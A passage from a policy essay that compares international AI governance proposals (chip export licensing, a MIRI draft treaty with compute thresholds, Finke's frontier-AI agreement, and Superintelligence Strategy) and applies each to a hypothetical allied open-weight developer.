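Their nonproliferation measures would affect friendly countries more directly. They want every sale of high-end chips to require a licence, except sales to buyers that have a good compliance record and report every resale. Their example of smuggling is a facility in Singapore that buys chips legally and sends them on to China. Singapore later became a founding member of Pax Silica, so having a friendly government would not rule out this kind of leak. They also want governments to test models' safeguards and to agree never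 to publish the weights of a model that matches an expert virologist. The ban would apply to friendly developers too.

### Limits that would bind every owner

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose to stop frontier AI development everywhere. Their draft treaty measures training by the total number of calculations.

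| Size of training run | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 calculations | Banned |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10^22 | Allowed freely |

The upper limit on training is low. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that amount, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B took about five times. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-class chips, worth about $500,000 in total in 2025, outside a monitored site.

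The draft would also restrict research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues estimate that better methods cut the calculations needed to reach a given ability by two-thirds each year. If that continued for two years, a training run at the limit would match one that takes 9 × 10^24 calculations today, which is more than either of those models used.

They argue that friendly countries could not be exempt. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and that the next developer might catch up in a couple of years if the United States and China paused together. The coalition would therefore pressure countries that stayed out, first with export controls and sanctions and then, if necessary, by disrupting their projects.

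This proposal takes owner-independent risk the most seriously, but it does not treat all countries equally. The United States and China would lead the council that governs the agreement, because they have the most power over AI. France would have to accept limits that Beijing helped to set and enforce, and could reasonably object. Scher and colleagues admit that neither superpower was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary halt because militaries want the dangerous abilities and nobody could verify that others had stopped. Scher and colleagues answer the objection about verification with inspections and chip tracking, but the objection about motives is harder to answer unless Washington and Beijing change their minds.

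In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers how a hypothetical agreement between China and the members of NATO to cap training might end. After a fixed period, a new organisation would decide when developers could safely do more training. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, roughly how long the fastest frontier data centre took to build. His main example of such circumstances is a country outside the agreement getting enough chips to catch up.

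That country could be a friendly one, such as Japan, South Korea or Australia. None of these is in NATO, so any of them could stay outside Finke's agreement and end it by catching up. He expects the signatories to press such countries to join.

### Rules that judge the programme

A government could also ignore the label "ally" and ask about the programme itself. Nobody seems to have written a complete rule of this kind for allies, but existing proposals and policies supply most of the parts:

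- **Security.** Can the developer keep its weights and methods from the thieves it is likely to face? The withdrawn chip rule and the Gulf approvals both attached security conditions, although mainly to chips.
- **Outside evaluation.** Can people who do not work for the developer examine a model before its release and report what they find? Hendrycks and colleagues want mandatory government testing, and Amodei has called for evaluators inside the companies.
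- **Release policy.** Who decides whether to publish the weights, and what would stop them?
- **Revocability.** Can anybody halt the programme if it becomes too dangerous?

Hendrycks and colleagues describe one way to make a programme revocable, which is to have chips stop working unless their electronic authorisation is renewed at regular intervals. They think manufacturers could add this to some existing chips with a software update.

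Allies would probably hate the idea if Washington alone issued the authorisations. The Atlantic Council reports that fear of an American "kill switch" is pushing Europeans towards their own technology. Finke mentions a fairer version from other researchers, in which each member of an agreement holds a key to the others' AI infrastructure and can stop their work by withholding it. Allies might accept this version more readily because they could stop American development too, but Washington might refuse it for the same reason.

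Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process set out in law, with clear and fair rules based on technical facts. Allies would also have less reason to fear an order like the one in June if they knew in advance which findings would lead to a suspension.

### One ally under each rule

Suppose a treaty ally of the United States has a company whose best model is six months behind the frontier. The company publishes the weights of every model it releases. The ally's government is friendly and likely to stay so.

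| Rule | Result for the company | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking by trust, as in the 2025 chip rule | Gets chips freely and may publish | Whether the country is on the list |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | May develop models but not publish the most dangerous ones | What the model could help a terrorist do |
| Scher and colleagues' draft | Must stop training anything close to the frontier | The size of the training run |
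| Finke's agreement | May train up to the cap | Whether the country has signed |
| Judging the programme | May continue if it accepts testing before each release | What the tests find and who can act on them |

*Superintelligence Strategy* would probably require the ally's company to stop publishing its best models. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2025 that some leading systems without safeguards already beat experts on many virology tests, and a model six months behind the frontier in late 2026 is newer than those systems. Doing well on a test is easier than making a virus, so governments would still have to decide what counts as matching an expert. A ban would also achieve little if only the ally obeyed it, because Chinese companies have published models closer to the frontier than the ally's.

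The company matters more to Scher and colleagues' plan than a typical friendly developer does today. They expected a pause by the United States and China to last a couple of years before anyone else caught up. With this company competing, the pause might last about six months, so the two superpowers would have to include the ally from the start.

The timing is also tight under Finke's agreement if the ally refuses to sign. If the cap stopped all progress among the signatories, the company would catch up with them in six months. A signatory that wanted to be free of the cap by then would have to give its four months' notice within the first two months. In practice it would have longer, because Finke expects better methods and data to keep improving models under the cap.

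American officials who judged the programme on its merits might well accept it for now. The company's published models would add little to what attackers can already download, and outside testers could check that before each release. Officials would still want to know how the company guards its methods and its unreleased models. They would also need the ally to agree to hold back any model that failed testing.

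If the company belonged to a hostile country instead, it would get no chips under the ranking by trust. The limits on training and publication would stay the same. Officials judging the programme would ask the same questions, but they would find it much harder to get honest answers, and they would also have to consider the danger that the owner might use the model against them.

If the company stayed in the allied country but advanced to within one month of the frontier, its trust ranking would not change. Officials who had accepted the programme because it was behind the Chinese open-weight models would have to decide again whether to accept it.
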